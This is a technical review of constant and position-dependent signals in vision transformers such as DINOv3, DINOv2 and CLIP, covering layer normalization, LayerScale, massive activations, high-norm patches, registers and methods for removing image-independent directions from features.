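# Constant, Image-Independent Signals in Large Vision Models and How They Affect the Reading of Features

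## Vision transformers, residual channels and constant signals

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a set of vectors, one for each small square (or patch) of the image and a few more that belong to no single patch. Other programs use the numbers in these vectors to classify the image, outline the objects in it or find similar images. Surprisingly, in at least one prominent model, some of the largest numbers hardly depend on what the image shows. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters in which a few entries of each vector grow very large and stay nearly the same for every patch of every image. These entries are a nuisance in practice because many common ways of reading the vectors give more weight to large numbers.

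### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the basic design. The network cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives HW/P² patches. It then multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of D numbers. Each vector is a token, and each of its D coordinates is a channel, which is different from the red, green and blue channels of an image. The network also adds a learned vector, the CLS token, to the front of the sequence, and the final state of that token serves as a description of the whole image.

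DINOv3's largest model uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, 4,096 channels and four register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any patch. A 256 × 256 pixel image therefore becomes 256 patch tokens, one CLS token and four registers, or a little over a million numbers at every layer. The original vision transformer adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, while DINOv3 uses the relative positions of patches in the attention step described below. In both models, a token's values can depend on its patch's position as well as its content.

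### The residual stream

The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, 40 of them in DINOv3, and each block has two branches. The attention branch computes query, key and value vectors from each token's vector. It compares each token's query with every token's key to get positive weights that sum to one, then uses those weights to average the values. Tokens exchange information only in this branch. The other branch, the MLP, applies the same small network to each token separately.

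Neither branch replaces the token. Each adds its output to what was already there:

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

LN stands for layer normalization, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After 40 blocks, the value in any one channel is the starting value plus 80 contributions. A large number that an early branch writes into a channel stays there until later branches add something of the opposite sign. Channel 300 in block 5 is the same slot as channel 300 in block 35, so it makes sense to describe a channel as large throughout the network.

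### Layer normalization

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation to make training faster and more stable. In the form now usual, which *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) writes out for a single vector, it reads:

LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − m) / √(s² + ε) + b

Here m is the mean of the token's D channels and s² is their variance. The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication, g and b are a learned gain and offset for each channel, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, a token with the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so before gain and offset the result is −1, −1, 1 and 1. A token ten times as large gives the same result, apart from the effect of ε.

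Layer normalization computes its mean and variance over the channels of one token. Batch normalization, the older method to which Ba and colleagues compare theirs, computes them for one channel over many examples. If a channel has the value 100 in every image, batch normalization subtracts the 100. Layer normalization subtracts only the average of that token's channels, so a channel that was far above the others remains far above them unless the learned gain shrinks it.

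In a vision transformer, each branch works on a normalized copy of the token, while the residual stream keeps the raw values. The raw values can therefore grow large without making the branches' inputs large. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design applies one more layer normalization to the final output before anything uses it.

### LayerScale

Deeper networks are hard to train, and LayerScale is a remedy for that. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, trained a small vision transformer at several depths on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. With the standard recipe, training did not converge properly above 18 blocks, and the runs with 24 and 36 blocks failed before the end. Their change was to multiply the output of each branch by a learned vector before adding it to the stream:

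x_next = x + γ ⊙ f(LN(x))

where f is either attention or the MLP, and γ holds one multiplier per channel. Every branch has its own γ.

All the multipliers start at the same small value. Touvron and colleagues used 0.1 for networks of up to 18 blocks, 10⁻⁵ for 24 blocks and 10⁻⁶ for deeper networks. At 10⁻⁵, a branch that produces the value 2 in some channel adds only 0.00002 to the stream, so the untrained network passes its input through almost unchanged. The branches' contributions grow gradually during training. In a trained 36-block network with LayerScale, the norm of a branch's contribution averaged about 20% of the norm of the stream.

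LayerScale improved accuracy moderately. At 36 blocks, the network reached 82.9% on ImageNet with LayerScale. Without it, the same network reached 81.9%, and only after Touvron and colleagues had retuned stochastic depth, a technique that randomly skips branches during training. A single multiplier for the whole branch, started at the same small value, gave 81.6%. Using one multiplier per channel instead therefore raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points at this depth, but by only 0.1 at 12 or 18 blocks.

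LayerScale does not enlarge the set of functions that the network can compute because, as Touvron and colleagues point out, one can fold γ into the weights just before it. They suspect that LayerScale mostly helps training find good weights. A network without LayerScale could therefore hold any constant in a channel that a network with it could, but LayerScale may change how likely training is to produce such a constant.

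Both DINOv2 and DINOv3 use LayerScale. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, started the multipliers at 10⁻⁵. When they added LayerScale and a high rate of stochastic depth to their baseline together, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.0% with a linear classifier but rose from 74.5% to 75.4% with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They kept both changes because the combination stopped the loss from becoming undefined midway through training. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) follows the public recipe for training a smaller DINOv3 on ImageNet, which also starts the multipliers at 10⁻⁵. The default in the software library documented in Hugging Face's *DINOv3* (2025) is 1.0, a hundred thousand times larger, so an untrained copy built with that default will not match the recipe.

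In *ViT-5*, a study of which newer components improve vision transformers, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe LayerScale's multiplier γ as a static gate, because it passes some channels and damps others in the same way for every input. They also found that LayerScale combines badly with SwiGLU, a type of MLP with its own gate. A base-sized model scored 83.70% on ImageNet with both, against 84.16% with LayerScale and an ordinary MLP. DINOv3 uses both, but it is far larger than the models they tested, and they leave open whether the problem persists at that size. Because γ acts alike on every token of every image, it is also an obvious candidate for the cause of a constant channel, though for DINOv3 that link is inferred and has not been measured.

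### Training without labels, and why people read the features directly

Models of the DINO family learn from images alone. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. For the image-level loss, each copy converts its CLS token into a probability distribution p over a large set of learned prototypes, and the loss −Σ p_teacher log p_student pulls the student's distribution towards the teacher's. For the patch-level loss, some patches of the student's image are masked, and the student is trained to match the teacher's distributions for those patches. Only the student is trained by gradient descent; the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. A third term, KoLeo, spreads the features of a batch apart. Siméoni and colleagues add the three terms with weights 1, 1 and 0.1, train for a million steps, and then start a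 further phase, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. None of these terms prescribes a value for any single channel.

Oquab and colleagues set out to produce features that work across tasks without fine-tuning, which means further training of the network itself. A linear classifier on the frozen features of their largest model reached 86.5% on ImageNet, and fine-tuning the whole network added only two percentage points. Siméoni and colleagues stress that using DINOv3 frozen saves computation, because one pass through the network can serve many tasks at once. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) gives a typical example. The study kept the 7B model frozen and trained only a small classifier, with about 2.1 million parameters, on its 4,096-channel features.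 That classifier starts with layer normalization.

Other uses take the raw features directly, without any training. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues classify images by finding the nearest neighbours of a CLS token. Siméoni and colleagues map the cosine similarity between one patch and all the others, and also show the three main directions of variation among the patches as colours. Cosine similarity includes every channel at its raw value, whereas a trained classifier can learn to give an uninformative channel a weight near zero.

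Interpretability researchers, who study what a network has learned and how it computes, have a further reason to examine the vectors. A DINO model outputs no class names or captions, and its prototypes have no human labels, so researchers have to look at the tokens to find out what the model has picked up from an image. This is easy because the Hugging Face library returns the hidden states of every layer on request.

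### What counts as constant

"The same whatever the image shows" needs a definition that one can compute. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, supply one for language models, and it carries over to images with little change. Write x(i, p) for the token at position p of image i. Then

x(i, p) = μ + pos(p) + img(i, p)

The first part, μ, is the average over all images and all positions. The second, pos(p), is the average over all images at position p, minus μ. The third is the remainder, the only part that depends on the image. Song and Zhong, who use documents instead of images, split the remainder further into an average for each document and a residual. They compare the scheme to two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effects of two factors on a measurement. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models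 via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses the three-part version, also for language models.

The constant signal at position p is μ + pos(p). A constant channel is one in which μ is large compared with the variation around it. After μ is subtracted, the relative size of the positional part differs widely between models. Song and Zhong put it at 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, on the same kind of text. These figures don't show how large the positional part is in vision models, but they are a reason to measure it rather than assume it is small.

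A made-up example shows how the arithmetic goes. Take one channel, two images and two positions:

| | Image A, left | Image A, right | Image B, left | Image B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 104 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Average, μ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position part | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Image part | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The four activations average 100. The left patches average 102 and the right patches 98, so the position part is +2 on the left and −2 on the right. The remainder is +2 for the left patch of image A, −2 for the left patch of image B, and zero for both right patches. The squares of the activations add up to 40,024. The average contributes 40,000 of this total, position 16 and the images 8. A method based on squared size would therefore attribute 99.94% of this channel to a constant and 0.02% to the images.

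The channel still varies between images. The left patch has a value of 104 in image A and 100 in image B, and subtracting the constant makes this difference as easy to see as it would be in any other channel. A large constant hides a small signal without destroying it, but we cannot tell from the constant's size whether the channel contains a useful signal.

μ should be computed separately for the CLS token and the registers, because their averages can differ from those of the patches. It also depends on the images used to compute it. If they are all photographs of dogs, any signal the model produces for dogs in general becomes part of μ and looks constant, so the test needs a varied set of images.

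## The channels that stay large in every patch and image in DINOv3

Most of what is known about DINOv3's constant channels comes from a short appendix by Siméoni and colleagues on outliers, meaning values far from the average. In early runs of the 7B model, some patches of sky and other plain background had vectors with unusually large norms. Adding four register tokens removed these outliers. With the registers in place, Siméoni and colleagues noticed another kind of outlier, in which a few channels had very large values although no patch stood out from the rest.

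### What Siméoni and colleagues observed

The DINOv3 paper examines patch activations layer by layer and at successive points in training. A small subset of the 4,096 channels reached exceptionally large values, yet the patch norms stayed stable. If every patch has the same few large entries, all the norms rise by about the same amount and a map of norms looks flat, so the usual check for outlier patches would miss these channels.

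The values are high across images as well as across patches. Siméoni and colleagues note that this differs from earlier reports on outliers in language models. The same channels stay large from layer to layer, and their values increase with depth, peaking at the output. This growth means that later blocks, on balance, keep pushing these channels in the same direction.

The values also grow during training. DINOv3 trains at a constant learning rate, and the appendix shows no sign of the growth levelling off. In long runs, Siméoni and colleagues also saw the similarity maps between patches get worse, which they treat as a separate problem and correct with Gram anchoring. The two trends could be connected, since a growing constant would raise the cosine similarity between any two patches, but Siméoni and colleagues report no test of this.

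The appendix describes the channels in words only, without a plot or table, and it leaves a lot open:

- Siméoni and colleagues don't give the number of channels, their indices or their magnitudes. "Exceptionally large" could mean ten times the typical value or a thousand times.
- They give no figure for how much the values vary. We know that the average μ is large in these channels, but not how large the positional and image-dependent parts are.
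- They discuss patch tokens only. The CLS token and the registers may or may not share the same large channels.
- They don't discuss whether a second training run would produce the same channels.
- They don't attribute the channels to LayerScale, or to any other component.

### Suppressing the channels and removing them

Siméoni and colleagues tried to neutralize the channels in two ways. During training, they applied L2 regularization, which pushes the channels' values towards zero by penalizing their squares. Performance dropped, and they concluded that the channels play a significant role in training. They also removed the channels from a trained model at inference. This made no significant difference to performance, which they took as a sign that the channels mainly carry "trivial or non-informative signals".

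They don't report how large the drop was, how strong the penalty was or which tasks they used, so each result can be interpreted in more than one way.

The penalty acts on a channel's variation between images as well as on its constant part, because a channel with average μ and variance v has an expected squared value of μ² + v. Training could reduce the penalty by lowering the average and leaving the variation alone, or by shrinking everything in the channel by the same factor, which would weaken any useful signal there. A strong penalty can also harm training because it competes with the main loss. Applying the same penalty to an equal number of ordinary channels would show how much of the drop comes from the penalty itself, but the appendix has no such control.

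The meaning of the removal result depends on where in the model the channels are removed. Suppose they are removed at the output, before a linear classifier w·x + b is trained on the features. If channel k always has the value c, it adds w_k c to every score, and the classifier can replace it by changing its offset to b + w_k c. Removing a constant channel therefore can't hurt a classifier trained afterwards. If the channel is nearly constant, unchanged accuracy shows only that its small variation adds nothing to what the classifier can get from the other channels.

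Removing these channels after the final layer normalization would be an even weaker test, since that normalization has already learned to shrink them. Removing them in the middle of the network would be a much stronger test. Every later block works on a normalized copy of the token, and removing the large entries changes the mean and standard deviation used to normalize it, which changes all the other channels too. If performance held up after that, the trained network would depend little on the constant. The published description is consistent with removal at any of these points.

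### Does "trivial" mean useless?

The two results don't contradict each other, because a signal can matter during training and be redundant afterwards. Large channels might, for example, keep the scale of the stream stable while the other weights are still changing quickly, and the final weights might then work well without them. Nobody has tested this explanation in DINOv3. Alternatively, the blocks inside the network might rely on the channels while the output doesn't need them. Penalizing the channels during training would then do damage, although removing them at the output would not.

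A value that is the same for every image carries no information about the input image, but the network can still depend on it, just as it depends on a learned offset. At most, the removal result supports the view that the channels add little information about the image that isn't available elsewhere. It doesn't show that the network could have worked without them.

Results from individual layers of the 7B model provide a rough check on whether the growing channels make the features less useful. Siméoni and colleagues found that linear classifiers improved smoothly from layer to layer, even as the channels grew. Depth estimation, object tracking and matching points between views worked best around layer 32 of 40 and slightly worse at the output. Tracking and matching compare patches by cosine similarity, so a growing constant could explain their decline. But depth estimation uses a trained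 linear layer and peaks at about the same place, so a loss of geometric detail in the last layers is the more likely explanation for at least part of the decline.

Work on language models gives some support to the idea that training needs outliers of some kind. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters that produce their answers from a separate, protected part of the residual stream. Outliers formed again in the protected part, which would not be expected if they were just a side effect of making one stream do too many jobs. Pressure to keep that part sparse (mostly zeros) made them larger. The parallel with DINOv3 is loose, because these outliers occur at the first token of a text rather than at every token. Sparsity pressure also differs from an L2 penalty, since a sparse vector can still have one huge entry, which an L2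 penalty would penalize most.

Diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, resemble DINOv3 in having a few channels that are large in all patch tokens, according to *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026). These channels are large throughout the internal layers, emerge early in training, and occur in models of different sizes. Disrupting them clearly damages the fine detail of the generated images but barely changes what the images depict.

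If the tests of removing these channels from DINOv3 mostly measured object recognition, they could have missed a loss of fine detail. But the channels may have different functions in the two kinds of model, since a diffusion model has to produce fine detail and DINOv3 does not.

*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) also concerns diffusion transformers and goes further, describing the large channels as a sparse semantic subspace, which is nearly the opposite of calling them trivial. It ranks channels by the absolute value of their average over the tokens of a single image, then compares the effects of disrupting the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked channels. But an average within one image can't show that a channel is constant across images. A channel with the value 100 in every patch of one image and 60 in every patch of another would rank high in both, and the difference could carry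 a lot of meaning. Nobody has published how much the large channels vary between images in DINOv3, so we can't rule out a similar but smaller variation there.

### Later measurements of DINOv3

As of December 2026, no counts or magnitudes for these channels in the 7B model appear to have been published beyond the original description. Papers on quantizing the model or distilling it into other models may contain some.

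In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from many points inside 15 vision models, including DINOv3 from the small version up to 7B, and ran nearly 90,000 evaluations. One of those points is the residual stream after the last block, where the channels should be largest. However, the team first standardized each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes any constant, so the accuracies can't be used to detect one. They do show that plenty of usable information remains without the constant. In the 307-million-parameter DINOv3, the final residual stream gave an average accuracy of 79.8% over 18 datasets, and choosing the best location in the network for each dataset added only 1.7 percentage points.

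The smaller DINOv3 transformers are distilled, meaning they learned to reproduce the 7B model's outputs. They have fewer channels, so they can't copy its large channels one for one, although they could develop their own. No measurements of their channel averages turned up. *DINO-Tok* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied principal component analysis, which finds directions of large variation, to the 768-channel output of the base-sized model. A few directions showed clear spatial structure, while many others were noisy and varied little. But this analysis normally subtracts the average first, so a perfectly constant channel would contribute nothing to these directions.

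A different image-independent signal does occur in the small, base and large versions. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, fed the models white noise. They took the keys from the last attention layer, subtracted the average over all patches and looked for directions in which neighbouring patches had similar values. Because white noise has no spatial structure, any such pattern must come from the model. They saw smooth waves across the image in the base-sized DINOv3 and a pattern aligned with the patch grid in DINOv2.

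In the base-sized DINOv3, 2% of the directions, chosen using noise alone, also held 65% of the variance between patches in natural images. In DINOv2, 8% of the directions held 53%. Some of this variance may depend on the image, since objects can also move patches along these directions. Still, when Lin and colleagues scaled the directions down, the share of images in which the base-sized DINOv3 correctly located an object rose from 42.5% to 68.1% on VOC07, a standard set of photographs.

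Lin and colleagues subtracted the average over patches before measuring, which removes whatever is identical in every patch, including any constant channel. Their measurement therefore doesn't replicate the finding of constant channels, and is closer to a measurement of the positional part, pos(p). Their result means that subtracting μ from DINOv3's features may leave a good deal of image-independent signal behind.

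They also looked for a cause by training the same architecture from scratch on the same data, once with a patch-level loss and once with an image-level loss alone. The pattern stayed strong up to the last block only with the patch-level loss. DINOv3 uses a patch-level loss, so the same experiment would be worth running on its constant channels.

### DINOv2 and the JEPA family

Published measurements of DINOv2 mostly concern a few unusual patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), for example, tracks the largest patch norm after each component of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions. It traces the outlier patches to fewer than 25 neurons (MLP hidden units) that are consistently very active at those patches. The largest norm can reveal one extreme patch, but it can't show whether some channel is equally large in every patch. DINOv2 could therefore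 have constant channels too, but no figures were found to show whether it does.

The same is true of the JEPA family, which learns by predicting the model's own representation of hidden parts of an image or video. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) grouped the vectors of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, into a small set of learned symbols. Different kinds of action shared a common core and differed only by degrees in how often each symbol occurred. A constant signal cannot explain this overlap, because the grouping assigns each vector to the nearest entry in a codebook learned from the same vectors. Adding a constant to every vector would shift the codebook entries by the same amount and leave the assignments unchanged.

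## Constants confined to certain tokens or positions

People often confuse DINOv3's constant channels with two other signals that don't depend on the image. In many vision transformers, a few tokens, usually from patches of plain background, contain huge values. In many models, every patch also has a component that depends on its position in the image. A method that removes one of these signals may not remove the others. Registers remove the huge values from the patches, but DINOv3 has constant channels even with registers. Subtracting an average token removes a constant channel but leaves a signal that varies with position.

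### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied individual activations that are far larger than the rest. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations all lie in the same two channels.

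They then examined the large versions of three vision transformers: DINOv2, CLIP (trained on images with captions) and MAE (trained to fill in the missing pixels of masked patches). In the second-to-last layer, CLIP and DINOv2 each had fewer than four massive activations, which appeared in the same channels for every image but at different patches. Their values stayed close to the same average across 1,000 images. These activations emerged only in the later layers, whereas in language models they emerge within the first few.

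MAE had no massive activations, but its channel 927 was large in every token. This resembles DINOv3's constant channels, although MAE's training task is very different. The plot covers only one image, so it is unclear whether the channel has the same value in others. The two patterns also seem to be separate in language models. Sun and colleagues found 10 channels in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B that were large in more than 6% of tokens, and none of these channels contained a massive activation.

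To test whether CLIP depends on its massive activations, Sun and colleagues changed the two largest at layer 13, where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, with CLIP classifying images by comparing them with class names. Setting the two values to zero reduced accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. CLIP therefore depends on the presence of these values but not on their variation between images, so they work like a learned offset. In the same test on the smaller Llama 2 model, average accuracy was 36.8% with zeros, 68.9% with averages and 69.0% with no change.

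An offset stored in one token can affect the others through attention. Suppose a token has 1,024 channels, one with the value 1,000 and the rest with values around 1. Its standard deviation is about 31, so layer normalization reduces the large entry to about 32 and the others to about 0.03. Almost none of the patch's content then reaches the attention branch, and the token's key and value vectors are nearly the same for every image. Another token that attends to it with weight p receives p times that nearly fixed value vector and, because attention weights sum to one, takes in less from all the other tokens.

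Sun and colleagues found that most attention in Llama 2 went to the tokens with massive activations, which contributed almost the same vector at every position. They also trained a small language model, GPT-2, with an extra learned key and value in each attention head to supply a constant vector directly. This model performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations.

### What high-norm patches contain

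A token with a huge entry has a huge norm, so it stands out on a map of patch norms. Timothée Darcet and colleagues described such high-norm patches in 2024. They argued that large models discard the local content of uninformative background patches and use those patches to store information about the whole image. The team proposed registers as a separate place to store this information.

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) disputed the claim that high-norm patches store information about the image. In the largest DINOv2, tested on 500 ImageNet photographs, these patches had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for ordinary patches. Within an image, they pointed in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them, compared with 72.8 degrees across all pairs of patches. Each image's average high-norm patch was only 5.5 degrees from those of other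 images. Wang and colleagues concluded that these patches mostly contain no information about the input, either local or global.

The angles don't justify such a strong conclusion. For vectors of length 434, an angle of 5.5 degrees corresponds to a distance of about 42, or nearly three-quarters of the length of an ordinary token. The vectors can therefore still differ considerably between images, and classifiers can use those differences. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, a linear classifier on one high-norm patch of the large DINOv2 reached 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% on a patch from the centre of the image and 85.6% on the CLS token.

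Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated Darcet's experiments and found the same pattern in the largest DINOv2. Classifiers reached 68.3% accuracy on high-norm patches and 50.0% on ordinary ones. Accuracy at predicting a patch's position in the image was 7.6% for high-norm patches and 45.5% for ordinary ones. A high-norm patch in this model thus combines a very large constant with information about the whole image, and has lost most of its local detail. This is compatible with the CLIP experiment, because fixing two activations at their averages leaves all the other channels free to vary.

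### Predicting the shared direction from the weights

Wang and colleagues also showed that the network's weights are enough to predict the direction of the high-norm patches. They started from the power method in linear algebra, in which a vector repeatedly multiplied by the same matrix turns towards a particular direction, almost regardless of where it started. The vector also grows without limit if the matrix stretches that direction.

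A transformer block isn't a matrix, so Wang and colleagues approximated it by one, for an imaginary image with a single token:

- **Attention:** A single token gives all its attention to itself, so only the value and output matrices matter. Without the division by the standard deviation, layer normalization is also linear. LayerScale is a diagonal matrix with the multipliers γ on its diagonal. Together these steps turn the token x into Ax + b.
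- **MLP:** They fitted a linear map to the nonlinear part, using its outputs for 100,000 random inputs, and obtained Cx + d.
- **The whole block:** With the residual connections, the block multiplies the token by E = (I + C)(I + A), where I is the identity matrix.
- **Several blocks:** Blocks 0 to i together multiply it by G = E_i ⋯ E_1 E_0.

The predicted direction is the leading left singular vector of G, the output direction that G stretches most. From layer 20 of 40 onwards, it was very close to the direction of the actual high-norm patches. A prediction from a single attention branch was up to 40 degrees off even in the later layers, so accumulation over many blocks matters.

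This explains the direction but not which patches it appears in, since the same matrices act on every patch. It also leaves out the added terms b and d, which could produce a constant in every token. The prediction's success is therefore little evidence about where DINOv3's constant channels come from.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the singular values of some weight matrices, using 30,000 images and about six hours on one GPU. In a test of segmentation without labels on the Potsdam-3 benchmark, the mean intersection over union (mIoU), a measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, rose from 67.0 to 70.3. The DINOv2 version trained with registers scored 61.0.

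### The neurons that choose the patches

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the choice of high-norm patches to the few MLP neurons mentioned in the previous section. These patches appear right after the layer 6 MLP in the base-sized OpenCLIP and right after the layer 17 MLP in the large DINOv2. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers ranked all neurons up to that point by their average activation at the high-norm patches and kept the top 10 in OpenCLIP and the top 45 in DINOv2.

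When each of these neurons has its highest activation copied to a chosen patch and is set to zero everywhere else, the outliers' large norm and the CLS token's attention both move to that patch. Random neurons have no such effect, even with equally high activations, so the effect depends on the direction that the selected neurons write into the residual stream. In OpenCLIP, several of the selected neurons have large output weights in the same channels, for example 408 and 579, which fits the finding that massive activations occur in fixed channels.

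Moving the outliers also confirmed that a patch loses its local content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP tends to misclassify a photograph with a misleading word written on it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% of the time after the researchers moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing.

Setting the neurons to zero reduced OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy by about 20%, but moving the outliers to an added empty token kept accuracy at 71.3%. The model relies on these large values, but it doesn't matter much which token holds them.

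This extra token, called a test-time register, requires no training. In the large DINOv2 model, it raised the share of VOC07 images with a correctly located object from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% reached by the version trained with registers. In OpenCLIP, the share rose only from 30.8% to 30.9%.

### Registers and their alternatives

Trained registers also move the large values. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in only one of the four registers, which received most of the CLS token's attention, and none in the patches. They interpret registers as learned offsets rather than storage, because replacing them all with their averages barely changed accuracy.

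If the model mainly needs an offset, one could build it into the attention step instead. Siméoni and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in the 7B DINOv3. The first, attention bias, is the method from the GPT-2 experiment, with a learned key k′ and value v′ in addition to those of the tokens:

softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′]/√d) [V; v′]

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the dimension of the vectors. The other, value gating, leaves the attention weights alone and adds a learned vector to the result:

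softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V + v′

With attention bias, the share of v′ that each token receives can vary, and the contribution from other tokens falls by the same share, whereas value gating gives every token v′ in full.

Siméoni and colleagues trained each version for 150,000 steps, less than a sixth of the final run. They compared linear classification on ImageNet with segmentation on ADE20k, a set of photographs with labelled regions:

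| Test | No remedy | Value gating | Attention bias | Four registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| ADE20k mIoU (%) | 53.2 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 |

They chose registers, which removed the high-norm patches and scored best on ImageNet. The scores alone only weakly support that choice, because the differences on ImageNet are tiny and the model without any remedy did best on ADE20k. The maps of patch norms differ more clearly. Attention bias left some high-norm patches. Value gating removed the clear outliers but raised patch norms in general. That may be because it adds the same vector to every token in every block, which builds in a constant signal.

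Darcet's team had linked high-norm patches to models with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3 (a model trained on labelled images). The base-sized OpenCLIP even has higher norms than a much larger version. The small and base versions of DINOv2 have no clear outliers, however, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model develops them.

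Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches in the large DINOv2 that attract a lot of attention without having an unusual norm, and concluded that high attention and high norms don't always occur together. However, they measured norms at the output of the last layer. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that the largest norms in this model drop there, which is why that study looked for outliers one layer earlier. These patches could well have had high norms before the drop, so a check for outliers should cover several layers.

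DINOv2 models with registers were slightly more accurate at every size. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.3% for the largest model and from 81.2% to 81.7% for the small one. The small model has no high-norm patches to remove, so at least its gain must have some other cause. The versions with registers come from separate training runs, so the gains could partly be chance.

### What a model produces for an image without content

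Photographs are poorly suited to measuring pos(p), the positional part of a token, because their content correlates with position. Sky is usually at the top, for example, so the average token there contains some of the model's response to sky. An image without content avoids this problem.

In a blank image, all patches are identical, so their tokens can differ only because of position. They can differ even in DINOv3, which encodes only relative positions. A corner patch has neighbours on two sides and a central patch has them on all sides, so they may divide their attention differently between the patches and the CLS and register tokens. In an image of white noise, the patches also differ in their random pixels, but averaging over several noise images largely cancels those differences.

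Lin and colleagues, whose white-noise test the previous section described, used this cancellation to measure the effect. They fed eight noise images to each model and subtracted each image's average key from that image's keys. At each position, they then compared the mean over four images with the mean over the other four. The part shared by the two means recurs regardless of the noise. It accounted for 0.22 of all variation between patches in the original DINO, 0.76 in DINOv2 and 0.95 in DINOv3. On noise images, then, almost all the variation between DINOv3 patches is a fixed function of position.

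Across 24 models, the share varied with the training method. It was between 0.08 and 0.24 in models trained with only an image-level loss, and between 0.48 and 0.96 in those trained with a patch-level loss, including MAE (0.67) and I-JEPA (0.54). When Lin and colleagues continued training iBOT, a predecessor of DINOv2, without its patch-level loss, the recurring pattern in the last block became much weaker within 10,000 steps.

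They call the pattern pareidolic, after the human tendency to see faces in random shapes. In their interpretation, a model that has to predict hidden patches learns strong priors about what a patch contains, and these show up when the image contains no evidence. The training experiments support the link between the pattern and the patch-level loss but don't test this explanation for it.

Positional patterns are easiest to see in parts of a photograph where the colour is nearly uniform. In *ElasticDino*, Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) selected such regions and measured how abruptly each channel changed from patch to patch. In DINOv3, these changes had an average correlation of 0.30 between channels, but only 0.12 with changes in the image. The channels thus tended to change together where the image hardly changed. Mizrahi and colleagues attribute this partly to position and partly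 to image-level information stored in the patches.

### Removing the positional part

A noise image also provides the directions to remove. Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub (2026), in *DINO-KNN*, follow a procedure from INSID3, an earlier segmentation method. They feed a noise image to the large DINOv3, scale each patch token to length one and stack the tokens as rows of a matrix F₀. A singular value decomposition, F₀ = UΣVᵀ, gives a list of directions, the columns of V, ordered by how much of F₀ lies along them. With the first 500 of these columns as the matrix B, each token f of a real image becomes

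f̃ = f − BBᵀf

and is then scaled to length one again. The subtraction removes everything that lies along the 500 directions. Suppose a token has only two channels, with values (10, 5), and the single direction to remove is (0.6, 0.8). The token extends 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 units in that direction. Subtracting 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) leaves (4, −3), which has no component along it.

Alasmawi and colleagues segment an image by matching its patches to those of a few annotated reference images. Removing the directions raised the average mIoU over eight datasets from 35.2 to 37.8 with one reference and from 48.1 to 50.2 with five. The gains are modest, given that the standard deviation between random choices of a single reference was 1.7. But matching improved even though the removal eliminated nearly half the directions possible in the model's 1,024 channels.

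Because this procedure doesn't first subtract the average token from F₀, it may also remove a constant channel. If all patches share a large constant, the first direction will align almost exactly with it. Lin and colleagues do subtract the average token, so such a constant stays in the features unless it happens to lie along one of their directions.

Lin and colleagues also choose far fewer directions. They keep a direction only if neighbouring patches have similar values along it, which they test with Moran's I, a standard measure of spatial correlation. They test the directions from strongest to weakest and stop at the first one that fails. This gives 62 of 768 directions in the base-sized DINOv2 and 13 of 768 in the base-sized DINOv3.

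They then shrink these directions instead of deleting them. If λ_j is the variance of the noise response along direction j, they multiply that coordinate of every key by

α_j = √(median λ of the remaining directions / λ_j)

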